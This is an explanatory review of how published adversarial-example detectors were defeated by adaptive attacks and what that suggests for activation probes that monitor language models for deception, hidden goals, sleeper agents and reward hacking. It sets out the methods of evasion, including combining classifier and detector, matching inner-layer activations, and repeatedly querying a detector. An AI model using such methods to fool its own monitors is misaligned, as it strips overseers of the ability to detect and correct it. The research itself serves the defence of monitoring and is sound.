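# Adaptive attacks on adversarial-example detectors, and what they imply for monitors that read an AI model's internals

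## Background: detectors for altered images and probes for language models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. Much of the early research concerned photographs, where a change too small to see could make a neural network name the wrong object with great confidence. From 2016 on, researchers published many detectors, extra tests meant to flag and reject such images, and most of them failed once an attacker knew how they worked. Developers of large language models now use a similarly built tool called a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal numbers and flags signs of deception or misuse. Whether the detectors' record predicts how well probes will resist attack depends a good deal on how detectors and probes each work.

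### An image that a classifier gets wrong

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in an image as a long list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel, and outputs a probability for each class it can recognise. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the best-known demonstration that small changes to these numbers can make the answer wrong. They took a photograph of a panda that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly and shifted each number up or down by 0.007, using a calculation on the network itself to choose the direction. That shift is about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The network's answer changed from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%, although a person sees no difference between the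 two images (result reprinted in a radiology review, *Convolutional neural networks*).

Goodfellow and his co-authors explain the effect by pointing out that much of what a network does is close to linear. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products, which gives w·x for weights w and input x. Adding a small change η to the image adds w·η to the sum. If each of the n input numbers moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The same small ε therefore has a larger total effect on a larger image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers. With an average weight of 0.01 (a figure picked for illustration), shifts of 0.007 add up to about 10.5, which is a large change for a score of this kind. Random noise of the same size changes the sum far less because its positive and negative contributions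 mostly cancel, so a network can tolerate noise and still be fooled by a calculated change.

Some researchers doubt that linearity fully explains adversarial examples. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) reports that Tanay and Griffin constructed classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. They attribute adversarial examples to class boundaries that lie close to the data at a slight tilt. Nobody disputes that adversarial examples exist, and they can survive being printed and photographed. OpenAI describes an altered picture of a washer that a classifier still took for a safe after the picture was printed on normal paper and photographed with a smartphone.

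Distortion is the distance between the original image and the altered one. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list three common ways to measure it. L0 is the number of pixels that changed, L∞ is the largest change to any one of them, and L2 is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If three values in an image change by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 and the rest stay the same, then L0 is 3, L∞ is 0.2 and L2 is 0.3. The panda picture has a very low L∞ and a very high L0, since nearly every pixel changed slightly. Carlini and Wagner use L2, and they judge a defence by how much distortion an attacker needs to get past it. A defence that forces the attacker to make visible changes has some value even if the attack still succeeds.

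A detector is a test added to a classifier to flag and reject adversarial examples. The one by Metzen and colleagues most closely resembles a modern probe. They first trained an image classifier, then made an adversarial version of each training image. Next they froze the classifier's weights and attached a small second network to one of its inner layers. They trained this network on both the clean and adversarial images to estimate the probability that an input is adversarial. They suggest that in a partly self-driving system, an alarm from such a detector could switch off the autonomous mode and call for a human.

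### What the attacker knows

How well a detector works depends on who is trying to get past it. Security researchers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change and when the attacker can act. Carlini and Wagner tested detectors against attackers with three amounts of knowledge:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector and simply tries to fool the classifier.
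- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of detector is in place and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker has all of this, parameters included, and can search for an image that fools the classifier and the detector at once.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. The clearest example is an attack made with perfect knowledge of the defence, but limited knowledge is often enough to attempt one, because an adversarial example made for one network frequently fools another, even one trained on different data (a property called transferability). An attacker with limited knowledge can therefore train a substitute detector, find images that get past it, and try those images on the real one. A detector that withstands an attacker with perfect knowledge should also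 withstand attackers who know less, while a detector that misses attacks from someone unaware of it will do no better against the other two kinds of attacker.

Metzen and colleagues tested their own detector against an attacker with perfect knowledge, which they acknowledged is a demanding assumption. A classifier usually has to give its answers to users, who may be attackers, whereas a detector's output can stay inside the system. It also matters when an attacker can act. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, separates attacks during training, when the attacker may control some of the data or the model's parameters, from attacks on a finished system. It lists query access, the ability to submit inputs and see the outputs, as a separate capability.

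### Activations and probes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict one property from the activations.

The idea of probing comes from research on image networks. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of a finished network and measured how well it could name the object in the picture. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine, and made sure the measurement never influenced the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of test images wrong, while a probe near the top of the network got 31% wrong. Later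 layers cannot hold more information about the picture than the pixels do, but they hold it in a form that a simple rule can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a lion, shown once as a photograph and once as a page of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph.

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

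score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token at one layer, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training finds the w and b that give high scores to examples labelled bad and low scores to examples labelled harmless.

A probe on a toy model with three activations per token might learn the weights w = (1.2, 0.4, −2) and the constant b = −0.5. For a token with activations h = (2, −1, 0.5), the products of the weights and activations are 2.4, −0.4 and −1.0. They add up to 1.0, adding b gives 0.5, and the sigmoid turns this into a score of 0.62. For another token with h = (3, 1, −0.5), the products add up to 5.0, adding b gives 4.5, and the score is 0.99. With the alarm threshold at 0.9, the probe flags only the second token. Real models have thousands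 of activations per token, but the calculation is the same.

A probe gives each token in a long text a score, and these scores must then be combined. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a basic probe that averages them, which dilutes the effect of a few harmful lines in a long document. Several of the paper's own designs rely on the highest-scoring tokens instead. Probes are attractive mainly because they are cheap to run. The monitored model has already computed its activations while answering, so a probe adds only a little arithmetic, whereas having a second language model read everything can double the cost. Google now runs probes of this kind in Gemini.

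Those probes flag users' requests for help with cyberattacks, while others look for misbehaviour by the model itself. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. They tested these probes on agents that pursue a hidden side task and on models that deny having a hidden goal. They also list earlier probes for sleeper agents (models with a concealed trigger for bad behaviour) and for reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success without doing the task. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained separate probes for false claims, omissions and evasive wording in AI agents' reports to their users.

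"Believes" is an awkward word to apply to a language model, and Hollinsworth's team avoid most of the difficulty by training on 163,016 transcripts that can be labelled from the text alone. In a typical transcript, the assistant gives a true or false answer, the user asks whether it was accurate, and the assistant says yes or no. The label depends on whether that last reply contradicts what came before. Half the transcripts contain a falsehood. Most of the full set is artificial, and for most of the models the team probed, other models had written all of the text.

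Zhang and colleagues' clearest evidence for the value of reading activations comes from a test in which two models, trained to have different hidden goals, gave the same denial of the same goal. The denial was true of one model and false of the other. A monitor that sees only the text cannot tell the two cases apart, but a probe (a larger one than the linear kind) flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. However, a probe only finds a pattern in the activations that correlates with the labels in its training examples, and they cite critics who warn against treating its score as direct access to a model's beliefs.

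### Two meanings of "white-box"

The term "white-box" means different things in research on attacks and research on oversight, and confusing the two leads to wrong comparisons between detectors and probes. In attack research, it describes what the attacker knows. NIST defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, which matches Carlini and Wagner's perfect-knowledge case.

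In oversight research, "white-box" describes what the overseer sees, so a white-box monitor is one that reads the overseen model's internals. In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim call monitoring white-box when the monitor gets a probe's readings of the overseen model, and black-box when it does not. In its essay *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, FAR.AI describes the usual black-box monitor as a second, trusted language model that reads the first one's outputs.

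The two senses of "white-box" are independent. An attacker may or may not have white-box access to a monitor, whether the monitor reads the model's internals or only its text.

### Counting the errors

Detectors and probes both miss some bad cases and flag some harmless ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the alarm threshold generally raises both rates and never lowers either.

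Suppose an AI agent completes 10,000 tasks and does something deceptive in 10 of them. A monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but catches none of the deceptive cases. A second monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks, or about 100. It is clearly more useful, though its accuracy is lower, at roughly 99.0%. Someone still has to check about 109 alarms, of which 9 are real. Accuracy is a fair summary when half the cases are bad, as in the training sets used by Metzen and colleagues and by Hollinsworth and colleagues, but bad cases are usually rare in practice.

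A high AUROC can also mislead. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The probe for false claims that Zhang and colleagues built has an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless turns, it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs, or 7 out of 37. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. The sample is small, and the researchers replayed the agents' transcripts through a different model and probed that model's activations. Runs in their benchmark also averaged 16 turns, and each harmless turn is another chance of a false alarm, so flagging 1% of harmless turns can mean flagging a much larger share of harmless runs. Anyone who claims that a monitor works needs to report both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate, and to define what counts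 as one case.

### The question

The detectors of 2017 look much like the probes of 2026. Both are classifiers trained on labelled examples of bad and harmless cases, and Metzen's detector even reads the inner layers of a frozen network, as a probe does. Carlini and Wagner got past that detector and nine others with attacks designed to evade them. This raises the question of whether monitors of advanced AI will fail in the same way if the overseen system learns about its monitor, can query it, or is trained with a penalty for being flagged.

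One view is that the attacks on image detectors are a precedent for probes on language models, because a classifier trained on examples still scores some bad cases as harmless, and a capable system or its training will find those cases under enough pressure. The other view is that the precedent does not carry over, because the image attackers had access to the detector and could set every pixel at will, while a language model has no such control over its own activations.

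## How published detectors fared once attackers knew them

Carlini and Wagner tested all ten detectors proposed in the first seven papers on detecting adversarial examples. Three use a neural network that learns to tell altered images from natural ones. Three rely on principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that describes data by the directions in which they vary most. Two are statistical tests of whether images look like natural ones. The last two check whether an image's label changes, one after blurring the image and the other after adding randomness to the network. The label is supposed to change only if the image is adversarial.

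Most of the tests used two collections of small images. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour pictures of ten kinds of object, such as trucks. The undefended classifiers got 99.4% of the digits and 91.5% of the objects right. Several detectors that did well on MNIST were useless on CIFAR-10.

### One search against two targets

Carlini and Wagner's basic attack looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier give a particular wrong answer. It starts from the original image and adjusts the pixels in many small steps. Each step follows the gradient, which gives the effect that a slight change to each pixel would have on the attacker's goal. The goal is to make this sum as small as possible:

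‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

Here x is the original image and x′ the altered one, so the first term is the square of the L2 distortion. The second term, ℓ(x′), is a penalty that shrinks as the classifier's score for the wrong class overtakes its scores for the other classes. The constant c sets the penalty's weight relative to the distortion.

An attacker who knows about a detector only has to change the penalty so that it shrinks when the image fools both the classifier and the detector. For detectors that are themselves neural networks, Carlini and Wagner did this by treating the classifier and detector as a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial". Suppose m is the classifier's highest score for any ordinary class, and d is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the image and negative when it doesn't. The extra class gets a score of (d + 1) · m. If m is 10, a detector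 output of 0.2 gives the extra class a score of 12, so the combined network classifies the image as adversarial. An output of −0.3 gives it a score of 7, so the network outputs the ordinary class. Any image that the combined network puts in the wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector, and the basic attack can run on the combined network as if it were an undefended classifier.

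Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious formula for the penalty often made a detector look much stronger than it was, because the attack's search got stuck.

### The results for the ten detectors

Six of the ten detectors were significantly weaker than their inventors believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. Against an attacker who knew everything about them, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner could get past every detector with images that a person cannot tell from the originals.

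The table gives the main cases. The last column compares the average L2 distortion that an attack needs without the detector and with it.

| Detector and data | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows the detector | Distortion, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse: an additional "adversarial" class (MNIST) | 98.5% detected | 100% of attacks succeed | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Metzen: a network attached to an inner layer (CIFAR-10) | 81% detected, 28% false positives | Complete evasion | 0.169 → 0.227 |
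| Li: PCA of hidden layers, first stage (MNIST) | 62% detected, 37% false positives | No adaptive attack needed | – |
| Feinman: kernel density in the last hidden layer (MNIST) | Detects the attack | Evasion | 2.05 → 3.81 |
| Feinman: dropout randomization (MNIST) | 75% detected | 98% of attacks succeed | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Feinman: dropout randomization (CIFAR-10) | 95% detected | Evasion | about fivefold, to 1.1 |

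Grosse's detector is the clearest example of a high detection rate that didn't hold up once the attacker knew the defence. Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an additional class for adversarial examples. The retrained network caught 98.5% of the attacks on digits and classified half of the rest correctly. When the attacker targeted this network directly, every attack succeeded, with only 10% more distortion. The attacker didn't need the network's parameters. Carlini and Wagner split the training data evenly between attacker and defender, and made images that fooled the attacker's own copy of the defence. These images fooled the defender's network 98% of the time, the same rate they had measured without any defence, and the distortion rose from 5.1 to 5.3.

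Another detector, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, relied on a quirk of the MNIST data. They had noticed that adversarial examples put unusual weight on the last principal components, the directions in which natural images hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner confirmed this on MNIST and traced it to the border pixels, which are nearly always zero in natural MNIST images but which a typical attack changes slightly. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the whole picture, and even on MNIST an attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

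Grosse and colleagues' other detector had the easiest task, because it only had to classify a whole batch of images as natural or adversarial. It used a statistical test called maximum mean discrepancy, and it couldn't detect a batch of 100 adversarial digits or even 10,000 adversarial photographs.

Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors from the papers, because the inventors hadn't released their code, even when asked. Flaws in a copy could explain part of a low detection rate, but they are a less plausible explanation when the copy worked well until the attacker took it into account, as the copy of Grosse's detector did.

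### The detectors that read hidden layers

Three of the ten detectors worked on the activations of a trained classifier, which makes them the closest predecessors of today's probes. Carlini and Wagner confirmed that Metzen's detector caught 99% of simple attacks. They then tried their own attack, which was stronger but still not tailored to the detector. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of these attacks and also flagged 28% of natural images. They found the detector hard to train and very sensitive to its settings, so a better copy might improve these figures.

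The attack that took the detector into account evaded it completely. It needed 34% more distortion than an attack on the classifier alone (0.227 instead of 0.169), but the images still looked the same as the originals. Carlini and Wagner then gave the attacker the classifier and a substitute detector trained on different data. Of the images that got past the substitute, 84% also got past the real detector, and adding 28% more distortion raised the rate to 98%. Carlini and Wagner report running this last test on MNIST, but in the same passage they explain that the detector is meant only for CIFAR-10, because it reads the inner layers of a kind of network that researchers rarely use on digits. "MNIST" is probably a slip for "CIFAR", but nothing in the paper confirms this, so the transfer figures are a little less certain.

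Li's method is the closest to a linear probe. It applies PCA to the activations of each convolutional layer (a layer that scans the image for local patterns) and gives the result to a linear classifier. An image passes only if the classifiers at all layers accept it. In Li and Li's own tests, on an older attack and a different set of images, the first classifier caught 80% of adversarial examples with no false positives. That is ideal for a first stage, because false positives accumulate along the chain. In Carlini and Wagner's tests, the first stage caught 62% on MNIST at a false positive rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10 at 40%. If five stages each rejected 37% of natural images independently, fewer than 10% would get through. The whole chain rejected 92% of natural MNIST digits and 98% of natural CIFAR-10 photographs, so Carlini and Wagner saw no need to design an adaptive attack.

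The kernel density detector of Feinman and colleagues did better, at least on digits. It measures how close an image's activations in the last hidden layer are to those of training images in the class the network predicts. An altered "3" that the network takes for an "8" should lie far from the real eights. This worked on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the altered image scored as *more* typical of its predicted class than the original did in 80% of cases, so no threshold could have separated the two. The attacker hadn't aimed for this. A strong attack on the classifier apparently pushes the activations well into the region of the wrong class, where they look ordinary.

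On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner evaded the kernel density detector by adding a penalty for a low density score. This nearly doubled the distortion, to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice something wrong with the image. The attack worked equally well when the attacker had only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used.

So the hidden layers gave no general protection, because the network computes its activations from the pixels, and an attacker who can set the pixels and follow the gradient can steer the activations too. Carlini and Wagner thought that reading the pixels directly was worse. They dismissed all such detectors as too simple, arguing that neural networks are meant to extract features that the raw pixels don't show. They ranked detectors that are themselves neural networks as the least effective of all. These detectors are weak because an attack that can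 fool the classifier can usually fool the detector as well.

### The partial exception

Feinman and colleagues' second detector was the hardest for attackers to evade. It uses dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each run, and measures how much the network's answers vary over many runs on the same image (30 in these tests). The answers should stay much the same for a natural image but vary more for an adversarial one, which depends on a delicate combination of small effects. When attackers didn't know about the detector, it caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It was one of the few detectors that did better on photographs than on digits.

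Carlini and Wagner first reused the additional-class attack, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. The attack failed because the measure of variation depends on the network's final probabilities, which range over several orders of magnitude, so no value of the constant c could balance the terms of the attack's loss function. They then dropped the combined network and searched for images that many randomly thinned networks would misclassify in the same way. Because these networks agree on such an image, there is no variation for the detector to measure. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

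The attack succeeded only by distorting the images more, however. On CIFAR-10 the distortion rose about fivefold, to 1.1, which was still invisible. On MNIST it rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people notice. Because the detector was randomized, an attacker with full knowledge had to find images that fool many slightly different networks at once, which is almost as hard as fooling a network one has never seen. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten detectors they hadn't completely broken, and the most promising direction for further work. This is hard to reconcile with their summary, which says that no detector helps more than slightly except on simple data, unless only visible distortion counts.

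### A detector built on interpretable neurons

A year later, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) proposed AmI, a detector that relied on an understanding of what individual neurons do. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, they argued that a face-recognition network names a person correctly because of the eyes, nose and mouth. They reasoned that an adversarial example must work through other neurons, since it leaves those features almost unchanged. AmI therefore checks whether the network's answer depends on neurons that represent facial features.

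To find these neurons, Tao and colleagues replaced the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and noted which activations changed most. They then pasted the original nose onto other faces and noted which activations changed least. Neurons that met both conditions were "witnesses" for noses. They did the same for the mouth and each eye, and found fewer than 20 witnesses for any one feature in any layer, out of as many as 4,096 neurons. AmI runs a second copy of the network that strengthens the witnesses' activations and weakens those of other neurons. If the two copies classify the face as different people, AmI rejects the image.

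The witnesses did track the features. A small classifier given only their activations could tell with at least 93.5% accuracy whether a photograph from the main test collection contained a given feature. A classifier given the layer that other researchers had treated as the network's description of the face was less accurate. As a detector, AmI caught 94% of adversarial examples from seven kinds of attack, none of which took AmI into account, and flagged 9.91% of natural images. Feature squeezing, the best competing method in the same tests, caught 55% and flagged 23.3%. NeurIPS, one of the main conferences in machine learning, put the paper among the top 3% of submissions.

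*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) concluded that it is not. Without designing an attack specific to AmI, Carlini picked a wrong name at random, altered the photograph until the original network gave that name with high confidence, and checked whether the second copy gave the same name. If it didn't, he tried another name. He succeeded with every photograph, in a median of 25 attempts, so he put AmI's detection rate at 0%, below its false-alarm rate.

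The 94% and the 0% measure different things. If each attempt has the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts implies a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI was still stopping roughly 97 of every 100 individual attempts. The detection rate falls to zero only because Carlini let the attacker keep trying and learn the outcome each time. He made the images without regard to the detector, but used its verdicts to choose among them. Such a detector has some value if somebody acts on the first alarm, but none against an attacker who can make 25 attempts unnoticed. Carlini also expected an attack designed for AmI to need far fewer attempts.

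Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, tested AmI with the published code and couldn't reproduce the original detection rates at the default settings. AmI caught 19% and 40% of two versions of an attack that pastes a patch onto the face, where Tao and colleagues had reported 97% and 98%. Ma and Ye recovered the published figures only by adjusting one constant, which controls how strongly the witness neurons count. The right value differed from attack to attack, and a defender doesn't know in advance which attack is coming.

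They then repeated Carlini's type of attack and found three images that got past AmI at the default setting. A much lower value of the constant caught all three, which they present as a 100% detection rate. But at that setting AmI also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 images that the face-recognition network had identified correctly, or about 92%. A detector that flags so many images is likely to catch any three, so this result is weak evidence that lowering the constant fixes AmI.

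AmI is probably the closest parallel among the image detectors to the hope that understanding a network better will make its monitor harder to evade. Tao and colleagues had real evidence about what their neurons represent, but no evidence that an adversarial example couldn't get the same wrong name from both the original network and its second copy.

### Better tests and the same outcome

By 2018 more researchers were testing their defences against attackers who knew about them, and some of the new defences seemed to withstand these attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at the ICLR conference that year. All nine papers claimed or suggested robustness against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence, but none proved it mathematically. Most of these defences try to classify adversarial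 examples correctly instead of detecting them, but attacks on both kinds of defence search for images in much the same way.

Seven of the nine defences seemed strong because of what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. The term does not refer to a model learning to hide its behaviour from a monitor. An attacker uses the gradient to decide how to change each pixel. Some defences contain a step that has no gradient, such as rounding, some add randomness that makes the gradient different on every run, and some chain together so many computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. The attacker's search then fails, even though images that would fool the model still exist. Athalye and colleagues replaced the step that had no gradient with a smooth approximation, averaged over the randomness, or restated the problem to avoid the long chain. They defeated six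 of the seven defences completely and one partially.

One of the seven, by Ma and colleagues, was designed to detect adversarial examples. An attack that changed each pixel value by at most about 3% of its range cut the method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5%. The two defences that didn't depend on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples throughout training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. The better of the two, by Madry and colleagues, kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10 under changes of the same size. Athalye and colleagues found nothing wrong with the claims made for it, but it still got more than half of the attacked images wrong.

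Later defences also failed, even when their inventors had tested them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of new defences evaluated this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They got past all thirteen of the recent defences they chose from three leading conferences, although nearly all of the inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

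Tramèr and colleagues aimed to show that each of the thirteen defences performed substantially worse than its paper claimed, not necessarily to bring its accuracy down to zero. For most of them, they brought accuracy down to that of a model with no defence. Their attacks succeeded against all thirteen, but they chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for all published work. They did, however, fix the list before they knew the results, and they reported every case. They also sent their findings to the defences' inventors, and all but one group, which never replied, agreed that the attacks worked.

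The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried, and they used only methods that were already published. Many inventors had tested their defence with an attack that broke an earlier one, changing it little. They had neither worked out which part of the new defence mattered nor aimed the attack at it.

One of the methods bears directly on monitors that read activations. The attacker picks a natural image from another class and alters the original image until its activations at some inner layer match those of the natural one. A detector that reads this layer then receives nearly the same numbers as it would for an ordinary image. Tramèr and colleagues found this effective against many detectors. It requires very fine control over the input, which an attacker has if they can adjust 150,000 colour values in small steps.

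In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues returned to detectors specifically in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*. An attacker has to fool both the classifier and the detector, but a step that helps fool one can undo progress on the other. Their method removes the part of each step that would do this. Unlike Carlini and Wagner four years earlier, they could work largely from the original code, which the detectors' creators had agreed to share.

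### Breaking defences by machine

Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. If that is right, the number of skilled attackers limits how many defences will ever be seriously tested. Whether an AI system can design these attacks also matters for AI monitoring.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well language models can break published defences. It gives an AI agent the code of a defence and asks for a program that produces images to defeat it. The agent gets 1,000 images and succeeds if its altered versions cut the defence's accuracy to less than half. In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe starting from 612,495 papers and narrowing these to 211 suitable defences with public code. They managed to run the defences from 46 papers, which gave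 51 working implementations. Most of the others failed because of practical problems such as outdated software libraries. They added 24 defences from a self-study course that had rewritten published methods to be short and easy to follow.

The results depended heavily on how tidy the code was. In the final version, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the course exercises and 37% of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4, the best single model the abstract mentions, broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did nearly as well on the exercises, at 75%, but broke only 13% of the real implementations.

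The earlier version also records where the agents got stuck. Its best agent on real code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to complete four steps in order:

- It got the defence to run on an image in 31 of the 51 cases.
- It obtained a usable gradient in 22.
- It carried out a simple one-step attack in 13.
- It completed a full attack in 11.

More than half of the failures came before the agent had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't contain. The failures on defences with obfuscated gradients were closer to the core of the problem. The agent could follow the gradient, but its attacks didn't succeed and it never worked out why. Giving the agent the paper that described the defence didn't help, and in some cases neither did giving it a paper in which researchers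 had already broken that defence.

Carlini and colleagues sometimes had to use simplified versions of the defences, or settings that may not be the best, so a success on the benchmark doesn't prove that a defence is worthless. The benchmark also includes other kinds of defence, so its figures don't apply to detectors alone. The 37% comes from the models of mid-2025, and many of their failures were ordinary programming problems, which newer models have quickly become better at handling. It's therefore safer to treat the figure as a lower bound on what AI systems can do. Even those early attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, so an attacker could afford to try many times.

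### Image detection in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still publish detectors at a steady rate, but many are now out-of-distribution detectors, which flag any input that differs from the classifier's training data, whether or not somebody made it that way on purpose. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 of these on adversarial examples. Like probes, all 16 attach to a finished network without retraining it, and many read its inner layers. The attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the detector, which is the easiest case for a defender. Lorenz and colleagues credit only two of the 16 with even partial robustness. Both use inner-layer activations, so reading the hidden layers may help somewhat against an attacker unaware of the detector, but most of the other detectors that read them also failed.

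Lorenz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly hard tests for such detectors, ending with adaptive attacks, but they don't regard passing that last test as the ultimate goal for this kind of detector. That is reasonable if the detector is meant to catch odd inputs that arise by accident, but it means that success on the usual benchmarks is weak evidence of how these detectors would perform against an attacker.

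*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) considers defences in general and finds two kinds that survive, both with serious limits. Adversarial training still holds up in tests, but it takes a great deal of computation for large models, protects only against the type of change used in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Certified defences come with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. That size is usually smaller than the largest change people would fail to notice, so an attacker can exceed it and still produce an image that looks untouched.

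## Why detection looked easier than it was

Detectors did well in their inventors' papers and badly afterwards, perhaps because the inventors tested them too gently or because detecting adversarial examples is harder than it seems. Carlini and Wagner drew both conclusions from the ten detectors they tested. The relative weight of these explanations matters because researchers can fix weak testing, and a detector that passed better tests would then deserve some trust. But if the task itself is hard, better tests will mostly reveal more failures.

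### Testing against fixed attacks

An experiment can show that a detector catches a particular attack, but no experiment can cover every attack, which is what it would take to show that the detector is robust. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, so the system looks perfect, but an attacker would search for the failure deliberately.

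Many researchers tested early detectors on the fast gradient sign method, the one-step calculation behind the panda picture. Goodfellow and his co-authors had proposed it to show how linear neural networks are, not as a strong attack. Li and Li based their blurring detector on the finding that a slight blur undid attacks of this kind. Carlini and Wagner pointed out that this blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of the 3×3 block centered on it, is equivalent to adding a layer to the front of the network. They attacked the network with that layer included and needed no more distortion than without it.

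This error is easy to make because the experiment is sound, and the detector does catch the attacks in the test. The error is treating those attacks as a representative sample of everything an attacker might do, when the attacker can choose an attack after seeing the defence.

### A property of the dataset

Fixed attacks can also mislead researchers about what adversarial examples are. The clearest case is the detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel, who mistook a side effect of MNIST's blank borders for a property of adversarial examples. Before attacking the detector, Carlini and Wagner tried to find out why it worked. They computed the average weight of each of MNIST's 784 principal components in natural and adversarial digits, and found a difference only in the late components.

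The makers of MNIST centred each digit on a slightly larger grid, which left a blank border around nearly every digit. The detector was in effect checking whether that border was blank, because the last 74 components consist largely of border pixels. Together these components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images, so even the faint traces that an ordinary attack leaves in the border stand out enormously.

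Fooling a classifier does not require leaving traces that a detector can pick up. The attacks used to test the detectors left such traces only because nobody had designed them to avoid doing so.

Bhagoji and colleagues had meanwhile built a stronger defence on the same idea. If adversarial examples depend on the late components, a classifier that never sees those components should be hard to fool. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 classifiers of this type, which kept between 9 and 784 components. Even the most robust of them was easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence. It kept 25 components, and fooling it took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the version that kept all 784. Bhagoji's design needed a simple, fully connected network, and when Carlini and Wagner applied the same reduction to a convolutional network, it added no robustness.

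Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from natural images, though one may exist. A detector trained on examples of both will use any difference between them, and a high score on more examples of the same kind doesn't show whether that difference is intrinsic or accidental.

### Rules for a fair test

Carlini and Wagner ended with five recommendations. Researchers who propose a defence should use the strongest known attacks, show that an attacker who knows the defence still fails, test on more than MNIST, and release their code. They should also report true and false positive rates instead of accuracy, including the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%. Carlini and Wagner admitted that much of this might seem obvious, but most of the papers they examined had followed none of it.

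In 2019, nine researchers published guidelines that go further. The group included people known for attacks and for defences, among them Goodfellow and Madry. They ask anyone who proposes a defence to state a threat model, because nobody can refute a claim of robustness that doesn't specify what the attacker may do. They consider success against an attacker who is unaware of the defence a bare minimum that suggests nothing about other attackers. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in 2017 only to show how weak some detectors were, and according to the guidelines, they regret not making that explicit.

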